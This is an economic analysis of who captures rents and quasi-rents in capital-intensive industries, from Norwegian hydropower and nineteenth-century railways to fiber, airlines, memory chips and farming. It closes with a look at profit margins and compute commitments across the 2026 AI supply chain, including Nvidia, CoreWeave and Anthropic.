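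A dispute over smaller plants shows why a government has to distinguish scarcity rent from quasi-rent. In October 2025, the Norwegian government proposed lowering the threshold for the rent tax from 10 to 1.5 megavolt-amperes, starting in 2027. The change could have raised the tax rate for about 800 plants from 22 percent to a combined 67 percent. The government withdrew the proposal after a majority in parliament opposed it. BAHR reports that the industry welcomed the withdrawal because companies planning large investments need to know which tax rules will apply once their plants are running.

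A river is irreplaceable, like Marshall's stones, but dams have to be built, and fewer people will build the next one if the tax also takes part of the return that investors expected on the dam. One solution is to let owners deduct the full cost of an investment immediately, so that the government in effect pays the same share of the cost as it later takes of the income. Owners who already built plants under the old rules benefit only if the deduction also covers past spending.

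### How the three industries compare

| Industry | Can anyone enter? | What can't people expand? | Who kept the money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining | Yes, with money for machines and power | The number of new bitcoins | Mostly suppliers of power and machines, plus miners with cheap power or valuable sites |
| High-frequency trading | Yes, but only the fastest firms win races | Fast access to a particular exchange | Exchanges receive a growing income from speed; trading firms' share is unclear |
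| Hydropower in Norway | Not without a suitable site | Good sites | The public, through taxes and fees, and plant owners |

All three industries are part of an economy that still pays wages. Most people who buy electricity or invest in shares have income from work, and part of the cost of mining machines and dams is the wages of the people who design and build them. In an economy without labor, both demand and the cost of expanding supply could be very different.

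Hydropower rents, for example, could fall if automation made competing plants cheaper to build and run. If the price in the Norwegian example dropped from 0.50 to 0.30 kroner, the rent would fall from 25 million to 5 million, even though the number of good rivers had not changed. If AI data centers needed so much electricity that the price rose, the same river would earn a larger rent.

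## Past capital-intensive industries: who kept the returns

AI companies resemble Bitcoin miners and hydropower companies, which need few workers, but they also resemble older industries that require enormous spending before the first customer pays. These include railways, fiber-optic networks, airlines, memory chips and mechanized farms. Customers wanted and still want what these industries sell, yet the people who paid for the equipment often earned less than the cost of capital.

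### Railways

In 1847, British investors spent £43.9 million on railways, or 7.3 percent of the country's GDP. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, compares this to spending over $1 trillion in the US economy of 2010. Almost all the money came from individuals. An index of railway share prices fell from a peak of 167.9 in July 1845 to 60.5 by October 1849.

Promoters had typically projected an annual profit of about 7 percent of capital. According to Odlyzko, construction then cost about 50 percent more than planned, revenue came in 30 to 40 percent lower, and running expenses took half of revenue instead of 40 percent. A line expected to cost £100,000 and earn £7,000 a year would have needed about £11,700 in revenue, with expenses at 40 percent. If it instead cost £150,000 and took in £7,600, with half going on expenses, it earned £3,800, a return of 2.5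 percent. The national totals for 1852 give a similar return of 2.8 percent, based on revenue of £15.0 million and invested capital of £268.7 million, if half of revenue went on expenses.

The network tripled between 1845 and 1852, while revenue per mile fell from £2,499 to £2,045. Companies kept building long after share prices began to fall, because they had already spent so much that finishing a line for a small return was better than abandoning it for none.

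Odlyzko argues that investors should have foreseen this, since their hopes implied revenue of about £60 million by the early 1850s, ten times the figure for 1845. Campbell (2012), in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, is less critical, finding that they forecast dividends well in the short term but not further ahead. On either account, they mistook a quasi-rent for a permanent income. The Brontës' railway had paid 10 percent for some years before its shares collapsed. Railway revenue did eventually pass £60 million, and reached £109.4 million in 1905, but too late to benefit the original shareholders.

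This outcome wasn't inevitable, since projects from a smaller boom in the 1830s succeeded. Their promoters had forecast revenue quite accurately by counting the existing traffic on roads and canals. But investors in the 1840s were adding to a network that already served many of the best routes.

Lenders and preference shareholders, who were paid before ordinary shareholders, did well in almost all cases. So did shareholders of small lines that larger railways bought or leased at high prices. Customers gained too. Before the railways, moving coal a dozen miles from the mine could double its price, even on good roads.

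In the United States, railroad stocks and bonds grew from $1.8 billion in 1860 to $10.6 billion in 1897, according to From Poverty to Progress' *Railroads, Engines, Chips, and AI*. *Changes in the Rates of Charge for Railway and Other Transportation Services*, Newcomb's 1898 government report, shows that railroads' average revenue for carrying a ton of freight one mile fell from about 1.9 cents in 1867 to 0.806 cents in 1896. Most of that drop came before Congress first regulated railroad rates in 1887, so regulation can't explain it. Other prices also fell, so the real saving was smaller than the drop in rates. But Newcomb's figures also show that each mile of track carried 87 percent more freight in 1896 than in 1867 and earned 18 percent less revenue from it.

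Many railroads could not pay their debts on such terms. Bradstreet's, a business newspaper, reported in December 1893 that companies in receivership (under court control) had 24 percent of the country's track. Daggett (1908) counted 40,503 miles of railroad that creditors forced into sale between 1894 and 1898. The trains generally kept running under new owners.

### What the railroads did for their neighbors

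Landowners along railroads gained from cheaper freight without running the trains themselves. Suppose wheat sells for $1.00 a bushel in the city, a farmer can grow it for 50 cents, and freight costs 40 cents. That leaves 10 cents a bushel for the landowner. If freight falls to 20 cents and the city price stays the same, the landowner's share triples to 30 cents.

Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, measured this effect. They mapped railroads and waterways to find the cheapest freight route between each pair of counties, then used those routes to calculate each county's access to markets. Farmland values rose substantially where access improved between 1870 and 1890. They estimate from this relationship that removing all the railroads in 1890 would have cut the value of American farmland by 60 percent. Atack and Margo, in *Agricultural Improvements and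 Access to Rail Transportation*, describe the same process in the Midwest of the 1850s, where farmers near a railroad plowed more land and the value of that land rose.

But land captured only part of the gain. *Growth Off the Rails* (Hornbeck and Rotemberg, 2024) estimates that the railroads' $8 billion of capital earned society a total return of 48 percent a year. The railroads kept 7 percent of that return, or about 3.4 percent a year on their capital.

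Hornbeck and Rotemberg's total is so large because they count gains in manufacturing that earlier researchers left out. American factories spent on average only about 80 cents on labor, materials and capital for every dollar of sales. If a factory near a new railroad made another $1,000 of goods with $800 of inputs, the country gained $200 that did not show up in freight savings or land prices. The total depends heavily on what would have happened to immigration. They estimate that without railroads, national productivity in 1890 would have been 27 percent lower if fewer people had come, but only 5.5 percent lower with the same population. They don't estimate who received the surplus, so some of it may have gone to manufacturers as monopoly rent.

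### Optical fiber

Telecom companies repeated the British experience with fiber-optic cables in the late 1990s. In talk slides on the crash, Odlyzko notes that the length of long-distance fiber grew fivefold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001. Companies spent more than $90 billion on fiber in four years, according to Internet News' *Railroad Shakeout A Precedent For Telecom Companies?*, and the bank Merrill Lynch estimated that only 2.6 percent of the fiber was in use.

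Varian, in *Telecom Crisis*, a presentation to the American communications regulator, blamed the crisis on a bad forecast and the unusual economics of laying fiber. The industry believed internet traffic was doubling every 90 days, or growing 16-fold a year, when it was probably doubling every year. Over three years, traffic would grow 4,096-fold at the first rate but only eightfold at the second. Installing 266 strands of fiber also cost no more than installing 24, so companies that dug a trench had little reason to install fewer. Better equipment then let each strand carry several colors of light at once, which added capacity without more digging.

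Bandwidth prices fell by different amounts depending on the route and contract. Light Reading cites TeleGeography research showing an average drop of 70 percent in two years on long-distance routes. In Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines*, a phone company reported that the price of a ten-year contract for one line fell from $12 million in 1999 to $1.8 million in 2001. Lightwave's *Bandwidth price collapse* describes wholesale capacity selling for 99 percent less than when its owners built their networks two or three years earlier.

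Unused fiber caps prices well below the full cost of a network, even before anyone uses it. Some carriers, including Qwest, objected that it was not really competing with them. *Telecom Shakeout, Part II* (Shread, 2001) reports Qwest's argument that the equipment needed to "light" a strand costs one to two times as much as laying it. But if laying costs 100 and lighting costs 150, nobody would build a new route unless they expected to earn back 250, while the owner of an unused strand will light it for anything above 150.

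The builders had borrowed heavily. Telecom companies owed $650 billion and defaulted on $14 billion of bonds in the first part of 2001, Internet News reported. Global Crossing and WorldCom, two of the largest, went bankrupt in 2002. Their suppliers suffered as well, with an index of communication-equipment makers' shares falling 86 percent between March 2000 and September 2001, according to the Dallas Fed.

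Bankruptcy cancels debts but leaves the cables in the ground. If a network that cost $1 billion to build earns $5 million a year, its builder makes 0.5 percent. A buyer who gets it from the creditors for $50 million makes 10 percent, and can do so at prices that would bankrupt anyone who built a new one. The second owner's return therefore can't be used to judge whether building the network was profitable.

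Much of the benefit of cheap long-distance capacity went to companies that needed to move a lot of data. YouTube started in 2005 and Netflix began streaming films in 2007, and both would have paid far more to deliver video at 1999 prices. Their success also depended on viewers having fast connections at home.

Those home connections were still a bottleneck after the boom. Varian pointed out that fiber within cities was still scarce in some places, and Odlyzko found that local phone companies' revenue held steady while long-distance carriers' revenue declined. A call or a web page usually had to cross both networks. When the price of one part of a chain collapses, the owner of the other part can maintain or even raise its price, as a chip owner can when AI models become free.

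### Airlines and the companies around them

Airlines have had disappointing returns for longer than the railway or fiber companies did, and without one large financial collapse. McKinsey's *The State of Aviation 2025* (2025) reports that airlines as a group have earned less than their cost of capital since at least 1996, when the data begin. It attributes this partly to passengers who choose mainly on price, low barriers to entry and high barriers to exit. The gap narrowed in 2023 and 2024, but Aviation News Online's *Aviation in 2026* gives a forecast return of 6.8 percent for 2026, still below a cost of capital of 8.2 percent.

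The airports and service companies that airlines depend on have often done better than the airlines. IATA (2022), the airlines' trade association, worked with McKinsey to compare them for 2012 to 2019, the last years before the pandemic. The table combines these results with those in Travel News' *Aviation value chain unbalanced*.

| Part of the industry | Yearly profit after the cost of capital | As a share of revenue |
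|---|---|---|
| Airlines | −$17.9 billion | not given |
| Airports | $4.6 billion | 3.0% |
| Ground handlers | $1.5 billion | 5.1% |
| Air traffic control | $1.0 billion | 4.4% |
| Booking systems | $0.7 billion | 8.5% |

An airline can move a plane to a rival's best route within weeks. Once a flight is scheduled, an extra passenger costs very little, so an airline does better to sell empty seats cheaply than to leave them empty. Airports face much less competition because few cities have room for another one, and neighbors often object to new runways. Booking systems are also shielded from competition, because an airline that leaves one disappears from the screens of the travel agents who use it.

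The four groups of suppliers in the table earned $7.8 billion a year above their cost of capital, which could explain only part of the airlines' shortfall. Had airlines received all of it, they would still have fallen $10.1 billion short of their own cost of capital. They might not have kept the money, since rival airlines would probably have used lower airport charges to cut fares. Passengers have been paying less than the full cost of flying, and shareholders have made up part of the difference.

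IATA represents airlines, which bargain with airports over charges, so it has an interest in showing that airports earn too much. But its pandemic figures weaken that case. In 2020 and 2021, airports fell short of their cost of capital by $34.3 billion a year, or 39.5 percent of revenue, compared with 20.6 percent for airlines. Their total shortfall over those two years was nearly twice what they had earned above their cost of capital in the previous eight. The apparent rent may partly have been compensation for the risk of owning runways, which cannot be moved.

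The pattern of returns has also changed. McKinsey's *Which Aviation Subsectors are Flying High, and Which Face Turbulence?* (2026) puts the industry's shortfall at about $14 billion in 2024. Passenger traffic had recovered, but McKinsey found that airports overall still earned less than their cost of capital, with large differences between regions. In the United States, part of the reason is public ownership. Local governments own the airports and run them to help the local economy rather than to earn a return, according to CAPA's *Airline profitability*, which describes an earlier version of the study.

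An industry with few competitors can still earn poor returns. Boeing and Airbus build most of the world's large passenger jets, yet the study that CAPA describes found that aircraft manufacturers earned less than their cost of capital, and McKinsey says they still faced considerable challenges in 2024. Designing a new plane is a huge sunk cost, and two firms can compete away most of the return on it.

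### Memory chips

Makers of DRAM, the working memory in computers and servers, alternate between large profits and large losses. One maker's chips can usually replace another's, so customers buy whichever is cheapest. A new factory takes years to build, and by the time it opens, the shortage that justified it may be over.

Suppose demand is again P = 100 − Q, running costs are zero, and each unit of capacity costs 20 a year. Three makers have 10 units each, so the price is 70 and together they take in 2,100 against costs of 600, a profit of 1,500. Each decides to add 20 units, which would raise its own yearly profit from 500 to 900 if the other two did not expand. Because all three expand, capacity rises to 90 units and the price drops to 10. The makers now take in 900 against costs of 1,800, a loss of 900. If the boom and the glut last equally long, their combined profit averages 300 a year,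 so an estimate based on the boom alone would overstate the rent fivefold.

Each glut makes it harder for weaker firms to survive. The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2010) names ten memory producers in a cartel case: Micron, Samsung, Hynix, Infineon, NEC, Hitachi, Mitsubishi, Toshiba, Elpida and Nanya. NEC and Hitachi had combined their memory businesses to form Elpida, which Micron bought in 2013 after it went bankrupt. Infineon's former memory division went bankrupt in 2009. By 2018, Samsung, Micron and Hynix held about 90 percent of the market, according to the hardware site TechPowerUp.

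Makers have also tried to escape the cycle by agreeing on prices. In the example, the three could earn 2,500 instead of 900 by selling only 50 of their 90 units. The US Department of Justice fined Samsung $300 million for conspiring to fix DRAM prices. According to the Connecticut Attorney General, four makers and 12 individuals pleaded guilty and paid more than $730 million, while Micron received amnesty for cooperating. The state also accused the makers of cutting supply to raise prices. The European Commission fined makers another €331 million, but exempted Micron because it had revealed the cartel.

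These cases prove that the makers broke the law, but the fines do not measure how much extra customers paid. The makers' conduct since their number fell is harder to judge. Chinese regulators began investigating the three largest makers in 2018, after a long rise in prices. Three firms can keep prices up without an agreement if each adds capacity cautiously, and from the outside this looks much like collusion.

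Memory chips still go through gluts even though only a few companies make them. Samsung's chip division and SK Hynix (formerly Hynix) both reported heavy losses in 2023. The high profits memory makers are earning in 2026 could be another quasi-rent, unless the makers have learned to add less capacity during shortages.

### Farming with few farmers

Around 1900, roughly 40 percent of the American workforce worked on farms. Today fewer than 2 percent do, and the country produces far more food. No other large industry has replaced as large a share of its workers with machines.

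Ricardo's theory of rent helps trace where the savings could go. Suppose a good acre yields 50 bushels, a poor acre yields 40, and working either one costs $160 a year. Because poor land is plentiful, grain sells for $4 a bushel, which just covers the cost of working a poor acre, and the good acre earns a rent of $40. Now suppose a machine that costs $40 a year replaces $80 of labor on each acre, lowering the cost of working an acre to $120.

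| Situation | Price per bushel | Rent on a good acre | Rent on a poor acre | Machine maker's revenue per acre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before machines | $4 | $40 | $0 | $0 |
| More poor land is available | $3 | $30 | $0 | $40 |
| No more land, and demand keeps the price at $4 | $4 | $80 | $40 | $40 |
| A single machine maker charges $80 | $4 | $40 | $0 | $80 |

In the second row, farmers bring more land into use until the price drops to $3, so food buyers receive the whole saving and even some of the old rent. In the third row, landowners get the whole saving. In the last row, the machine maker gets all of it, because a farmer is no worse off paying $80 for the machine than paying $80 in wages.

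American history looks most like the second row. Households spent about a sixth of their disposable income on food in 1960 and spend a little over a tenth now. Rising incomes explain part of the decline, and much of the money goes to shops, restaurants and food companies rather than farms. But food could hardly have become so affordable if landowners and machine makers had kept most of the savings. Better seeds and fertilizer also helped by raising yields per acre, which made the supply of land matter less. People who left farming could earn wages elsewhere, which gave them money to buy the cheaper food.

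Farm subsidies offer a more precise test of how much income landowners can capture. Some American subsidies depend on what a farm planted in the past rather than what it grows now. They go to the farmer, who may be a tenant, and don't change the cost of growing anything. In theory, tenants bid against one another for subsidized land until the rent has risen by the full amount of the subsidy.

*The Incidence of U.S. Agricultural Subsidies on Farmland Rental Rates* (Kirwan, 2009) found that tenants kept 75 percent of the subsidy and landowners got 25 percent. *Who Really Benefits from Agricultural Subsidies?* (Kirwan and Roberts) later matched subsidies to individual fields instead of whole farms, and estimated that landlords captured only 10 to 25 cents of each extra subsidy dollar. Estimates from whole-farm data on the same farms ranged from 20 to 79 cents. Landlords received less when the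 tenant ran a larger farm or had rented the land for longer. Kirwan and Roberts think tenants have bargaining power because a landlord may have few other people to rent to.

A landowner who farms their own land keeps the entire subsidy, and can sell the land for more if buyers expect the payments to continue. The buyer then earns only an ordinary return, like the manufacturer who pays full price for one of Marshall's irreplaceable stones. Subsidies can therefore raise land prices without making the next generation of farmers better off.

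The subsidy studies show limits to applying Ricardo's theory to AI. Owning something scarce gives bargaining power, but the owner needs several bidders to collect the full rent. If only one or two companies want a large site for a data center, they may pay less than it is worth to them and keep the difference.

### Why some owners kept more than others

| Industry | What those who paid for the equipment earned | How rivals added capacity | Who else gained |
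|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1840s | About 2.8% a year by 1852 | New lines, with Parliament's approval | Passengers, shippers and lenders |
| US railroads, to 1890 | About 3.4% a year | New lines | Landowners, shippers and manufacturers |
| Optical fiber, around 2000 | Heavy losses, many bankruptcies | New cables and better equipment on old ones | Internet companies and their users |
| Airlines, 2012–2019 | 2.4 points below the cost of capital | Planes moved from other routes | Passengers, some suppliers |
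| Memory chips | Large profits and losses in turn | New factories, after a delay | Buyers during gluts |
| US farms | Varied with land ownership | More land and higher yields | Food buyers, landowners |

Owners did best where rivals could not add capacity quickly. Airports are hard to copy because of their sites, and booking systems because travel agents already use them. Memory-chip makers are protected only until the next factory opens. Aircraft makers also had few competitors but did less well, so having few competitors was not enough by itself.

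Durable equipment prolonged the effects of bad investments. A railway that should never have been built still carries freight after a bankruptcy, whoever owns it, and holds down its neighbor's rates. This is bad for investors and very good for customers, who may for decades pay prices too low to cover the cost of replacing the equipment.

Governments affected who kept the returns. Parliament helped cause the railway overbuilding by approving 4,538 miles of line in 1846, almost twice the length of the existing network. Antitrust authorities broke up the memory-chip cartel, and regulators limit what many airports may charge. A railway or an airport with no nearby rival could have earned far more without price limits, so its modest return is weak evidence of competition.

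These industries are also not a random sample. People remember the railway boom of the 1840s because so many investors lost money, and pay less attention to the boom of the 1830s, which turned out well. A list with more of these less famous successes might show better returns for builders.

### How AI hardware differs

Railway track and fiber last for decades, whereas AI chips wear out or become outdated within a few years. A glut of chips could therefore end sooner. Suppose builders have installed twice as much capacity as customers need, they add no more, and demand grows by 10 percent a year. If a fifth of the original chips fail each year, demand catches up with capacity after about two years. If the capacity is instead fiber that lasts 25 years, and 4 percent of it fails each year, demand takes about five years to catch up.

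This works only for chips that stop running. An outdated chip can keep competing as long as its revenue covers its electricity, as old Bitcoin machines do, and newer chips add to the glut. Its owner may lose most of the investment while prices stay low. Chip investors thus have less time to earn their money back than railway investors had, and customers can't count on decades of cheap capacity after a crash.

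Data centers resemble fiber networks in that both combine lasting and short-lived parts. The equipment that lights a fiber strand improves quickly and costs at least as much as laying the strand. In a data center, the building and grid connection last. A new owner could acquire them cheaply after a bankruptcy but would still have to buy chips.

Short-lived equipment is also better for suppliers, who sell replacements even when their customers stop expanding. If data centers with 100 units of chips expand by 50 units in a year and replace a fifth of their original stock, they buy 70 units. If expansion then stops, they need only 30 replacements a year for their 150 units, so the chip maker's sales fall by 57 percent. With equipment that lasts 25 years, sales would fall from 54 units to 6, or by 89 percent. Chip makers would probably suffer less than the makers of fiber equipment did, but a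 fall of more than half could still eliminate their quasi-rents.

The largest builders of AI data centers use much of the capacity themselves, whereas most fiber companies sold theirs to others. When the price of fiber capacity collapsed, those companies lost money and their customers gained. If the price of computing collapsed, a hyperscaler would lose money on the computing it rents out, but its own AI products would benefit from plentiful capacity, and it might buy failed competitors' sites at a discount. A neocloud that has borrowed to buy chips and only rents them out would be in much the same position as the fiber companies.

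## Company accounts: who profits along the AI supply chain

People could work out who had gained from the railway and fiber booms only after the booms ended. AI companies' accounts so far cover only boom years, but profits already differ enormously between layers of the supply chain.

| Company | Period | Revenue | Gross margin | Operating margin | Net profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Quarter to October 2026 | $115.8 billion | 74.8% | 67% | $65.3 billion |
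| CoreWeave | Quarter to September 2026 | $3.7 billion | 62%, before depreciation | 6% | −$0.7 billion |
| Anthropic | Quarter to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | About 85% in the first half of 2026 | −3% | −$23.3 billion |
| OpenAI | 2025 | $13.1 billion | Not published | −160% | −$60.4 billion |

OpenAI's figures come from the journalist Ed Zitron's reporting on its audited accounts, which the *Financial Times* verified, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors. These figures are the oldest in the table, but Nvidia's operating profit for a single quarter was more than twice the other three companies' combined revenue, even with a full year of OpenAI's revenue included.

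### Nvidia and its suppliers

Nvidia designs chips but pays other companies to make them. Its direct costs were about $29 billion in the quarter, calculated from its published revenue and gross margin. This covers TSMC, which manufactures the chips, as well as the memory makers and all other parts suppliers. ASML, which builds TSMC's chip-printing machines, is paid out of TSMC's share. Together, these companies therefore earned far less from Nvidia's sales than Nvidia's $77.5 billion, even if they had no costs. They may still earn high returns on their own capital, and they have other customers.

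Nvidia's return on capital is high enough that even a rough calculation shows some of its profit is rent. At the quarter's pace, it earns $310 billion a year before tax. If investors require a return of 10 percent a year, Nvidia would need $3.1 trillion of capital for none of this profit to be rent. Counting past research as capital barely changes this conclusion. All operating expenses, including research, came to $9.2 billion in the quarter. Five years of spending at that rate would add $184 billion of capital, on which investors would require about $18 billion a year.

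Chip designers as a group earn less rent than this, because other companies also spent money on AI chips and got little back.

The kind of rent Nvidia earns is harder to identify. Its revenue doubled in a year without its gross margin falling below the earlier 73.4 percent. In models of free entry, margins fall because new firms add supply, whereas Nvidia itself supplied more to meet higher demand.

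Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to between 71 and 72 percent next quarter, on revenue of $130 billion, give or take 3 percent, according to the outlook reprinted in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*. Revenue would be 12 percent higher than in the quarter just reported, but next quarter has an extra week. Revenue per week would rise by only about 4 percent, and weekly gross profit would stay at about $6.6 billion.

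A fall of three points could mean that memory makers are charging more, which would move some of the rent to them, or that customers are getting lower prices. It could also come from the cost of starting production of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems, in which case it would soon pass.

### CoreWeave's third quarter

Like many companies with expensive equipment, CoreWeave emphasizes adjusted earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization, which were 62 percent of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The table goes from these earnings to the net loss, using figures from CoreWeave's results cited in *Who Captures the Most Margin in AI?* (Tunguz, 2026).

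| | $ million | Per $100 of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3,661 | 100 |
| Running costs | −1,401 | −38 |
| **Adjusted earnings before depreciation** | **2,260** | **62** |
| Depreciation and amortization | −1,890 | −52 |
| Stock-based pay and other adjustments | −163 | −4 |
| **Operating profit** | **207** | **6** |
| Net interest | −846 | −23 |
| Tax and other items | −70 | −2 |
| **Net loss** | **−709** | **−19** |

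Depreciation is the part of the equipment's purchase price that CoreWeave charges to this quarter. CoreWeave paid Nvidia and other equipment makers when it bought the machines, but it still has to recover that money from customers. Of every $100 customers pay, $52 covers depreciation and $23 goes to lenders. The total of $75 is more than the apparent margin of $62.

The lenders' $23 isn't necessarily rent either. *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the yield on some CoreWeave bonds recently exceeded 16 percent. Investors who demand that much see a serious risk that CoreWeave won't repay them, and most of the interest may only compensate them for that risk.

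CoreWeave's return on capital is very low. If it depreciates its equipment over six years on average, the quarter's depreciation implies that the equipment cost about $45 billion. Operating profit of $0.8 billion a year is a return of less than 2 percent on that cost. This understates what the equipment will earn in a full year, because some of it had only just started to generate revenue.

The result also depends on how long the chips really last. If the same equipment lasted four years, depreciation would be $2.8 billion a quarter and CoreWeave would have an operating loss of about $740 million. If it lasted eight years, CoreWeave would have an operating profit of about $680 million, still too little to pay the interest.

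Some evidence supports a longer useful life for chips. In August, CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told investors that even older chips were renting at prices last seen years ago, according to Fortune (2026). But if those prices only reflect a quasi-rent from the shortage of new chips, a useful life estimated now would be too long.

Higher interest has offset most of CoreWeave's gain from growth. The company's *Record Second Quarter Revenue and Revenue Backlog Highlight Unprecedented Demand* gives an operating loss of $49 million and net interest of $640 million for the previous quarter. Operating profit therefore improved by $256 million between the two quarters, while interest rose by $206 million, or four fifths of that improvement.

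EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026) puts CoreWeave's planned capital spending for 2026 at $37 billion to $39 billion, almost three times its expected revenue. For now, CoreWeave is paying equipment makers and builders much more than it receives from its customers.

CoreWeave's losses may not last, because new customers are agreeing to pay more than twice as much per megawatt of capacity as existing customers pay on average. Higher prices for chips, sites and loans could still absorb the difference. Customers who signed early have kept part of the gain from the shortage because their older contracts set lower prices.

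### Correcting an estimate of who gets the margin

Tunguz, a venture capitalist, used CoreWeave's accounts to estimate how gross profit divides between the layers. Because each layer sells in different units, he converted every price into dollars per watt of computing capacity per year. Electricity costs about $0.80. A data center operator charges $1.98 for the building and electricity together. A neocloud charges $9 for computing, and a company that runs AI models on it charges $15. An application company with a gross margin of 40 percent would have to charge $25.

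Each layer's gross profit is its price minus what it pays the layer below. By this measure, neoclouds get 28 percent, but Tunguz notes that this is before depreciation on their chips. The last column of the table applies CoreWeave's cost structure to the neocloud's $9.

| Who receives the money | Tunguz's split ($ per watt) | Share | After neocloud costs ($ per watt) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
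| Power supplier | 0.80 | 3% | 0.80 | 3% |
| Data center operator | 1.18 | 5% | 1.18 | 5% |
| Neocloud | 7.02 | 28% | 0.51 | 2% |
| Neocloud's staff and other costs | – | – | 1.86 | 7% |
| Makers of chips and other equipment | – | – | 4.65 | 19% |
| Company running the models | 6.00 | 24% | 6.00 | 24% |
| Application company | 10.00 | 40% | 10.00 | 40% |

The neocloud's share falls from 28 percent to 2 percent, and its remaining $0.51 doesn't cover interest of about $2.08. The largest part of its supposed profit goes to the equipment makers, which Tunguz's list of layers omits. If three quarters of their $4.65 went to Nvidia, and Nvidia kept two thirds of that as operating profit, it would earn about $2.30 per watt, more than four times what the neocloud earns.

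The corrected split still doesn't isolate rent. Tunguz counts the power supplier's whole revenue as profit because its costs aren't known, and the data center operator has to recover the cost of its building from its share. The $15 price comes from a simulated service running one particular model and excludes the cost of training it. The application company's 40 percent margin is an assumption. If the margin were 20 percent, customers would pay $18.75 instead of $25, and the company would keep $3.75 instead of $10.

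### What AI developers pay for computing

Anthropic's accounts give a better view of the model layer because the company published them in detail before listing its shares. Serving customers cost $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.28 billion (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*), which implies a gross margin of about 85 percent. The margin rose from about 12 percent a year earlier because revenue grew fourteenfold while the cost of serving customers little more than doubled.

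Anthropic's gross margin leaves out most of its computing costs, which go to research and training. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) describes a broader measure that Anthropic calls compute efficiency, which is revenue divided by all spending on compute and infrastructure. The ratio was about 0.7 in the last quarter of 2025, so customers paid Anthropic less than it spent on computing.

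| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.73 billion | $3.39 billion | 1.40 |
| Second | $11.56 billion | $5.56 billion | 2.08 |
| Third | $16.96 billion | $9.86 billion | 1.72 |

The drop in the third quarter is real. Sacra's *Anthropic* gives revenue of $16.956 billion and compute spending of $9.863 billion from the amended prospectus, which is $1.72 of revenue for each dollar of compute spending.

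*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes Anthropic attributing the quarter's operating loss mainly to two items. The first is $5.0 billion spent on computing capacity rented at short notice, which Anthropic says costs "significantly more" than capacity bought through multi-year contracts. The second is a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations, which doesn't affect the compute ratio.

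Short-term compute could explain the whole drop in the ratio if it cost Anthropic about 50 percent more than the multi-year price. The ratio would have stayed at 2.08 if Anthropic had spent $8.15 billion on compute, $1.7 billion less than it did. It would have saved that much if the short-term compute had cost $3.3 billion, at the multi-year price, instead of $5.0 billion.

Price cuts mattered less. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that cheaper new models and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. Adding that amount back raises the ratio only to 1.78. In the third quarter, owners of spare computing capacity took more of Anthropic's margin than its competitors did.

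OpenAI paid its main supplier even more relative to its size. Nearly half of its $34 billion in costs in 2025 went to Microsoft. OpenAI therefore paid Microsoft more than it received from its own customers, and investors covered the difference.

The bank Barclays estimates that for every $100 AI developers earn, $35 to $40 goes to the three largest cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) for running models, according to Huxiu's *模型公司每赚100美元，云厂商拿走近40美元* (2026). The cloud companies keep $10 to $20 of that as operating profit, a margin of 35 to 45 percent, and spend the rest on chips, electricity and other costs.

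Barclays built these numbers partly from two hypothetical developers, because the clouds don't publish separate accounts for this business. The cloud profits also include a share of some developers' revenue, under agreements that Barclays expects to end gradually after 2028. Some of the margin may therefore be a return on past investments in the developers rather than profit from renting out chips.

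The large clouds' operating margins of 35 to 45 percent are far above CoreWeave's 6 percent, although they all rent out computing. Large clouds can borrow more cheaply, and some design their own chips, which lets them avoid paying part of Nvidia's margin. They may also have more pricing power over customers who already store data with them. Operating margins alone can't separate these causes, and they are a poor guide to return on capital when the equipment is so expensive.

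Developers' gross margins depend heavily on accounting choices. Suppose a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud company, which keeps $20 and passes on $80, and the developer spends $30 running the model. The developer's gross profit is $50. Its gross margin is 50 percent if it reports the full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's $20 as a direct cost, but 62.5 percent if it reports only the $80 as revenue.

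Barclays modeled two hypothetical AI developers with adjusted gross margins of about 55 and 38 percent. The first sold mostly pay-as-you-go access, which earns more per unit of computing, and the second sold mostly subscriptions. They also recorded revenue and training costs differently. Barclays expects developers' margins to fall as competition grows and more computing becomes available.

### How much computing Anthropic has promised to buy

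Estimates of Anthropic's commitments range from $518 billion to over $900 billion. They conflict mainly because they count different contracts at different dates.

| Total | Where it comes from | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | Confidential draft, September 2026 | Deals with six suppliers, including some that Anthropic can cancel |
| $630 billion | Public filing of October 26 | Seven large contracts |
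| About $800 billion | Unofficial tally of the same filing | A reader's own total, because Anthropic had left the official one blank |
| $895.4 billion | Amendment of November 2 | All purchase commitments and leases, including short-term ones and leases that haven't started |
| $900.9 billion | Amendment of November 10 | The same, updated |

The first total comes from *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters report published by KSL. It is the sum of $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft, $161.2 billion for chips leased through Broadcom, up to $84.5 billion for Elon Musk's xAI, and about $20 billion for the chip maker AMD. Anthropic could cancel most of the xAI deal with 90 days' notice. The second total comes from Tully, and 70 percent of it cannot be canceled. The third comes from *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

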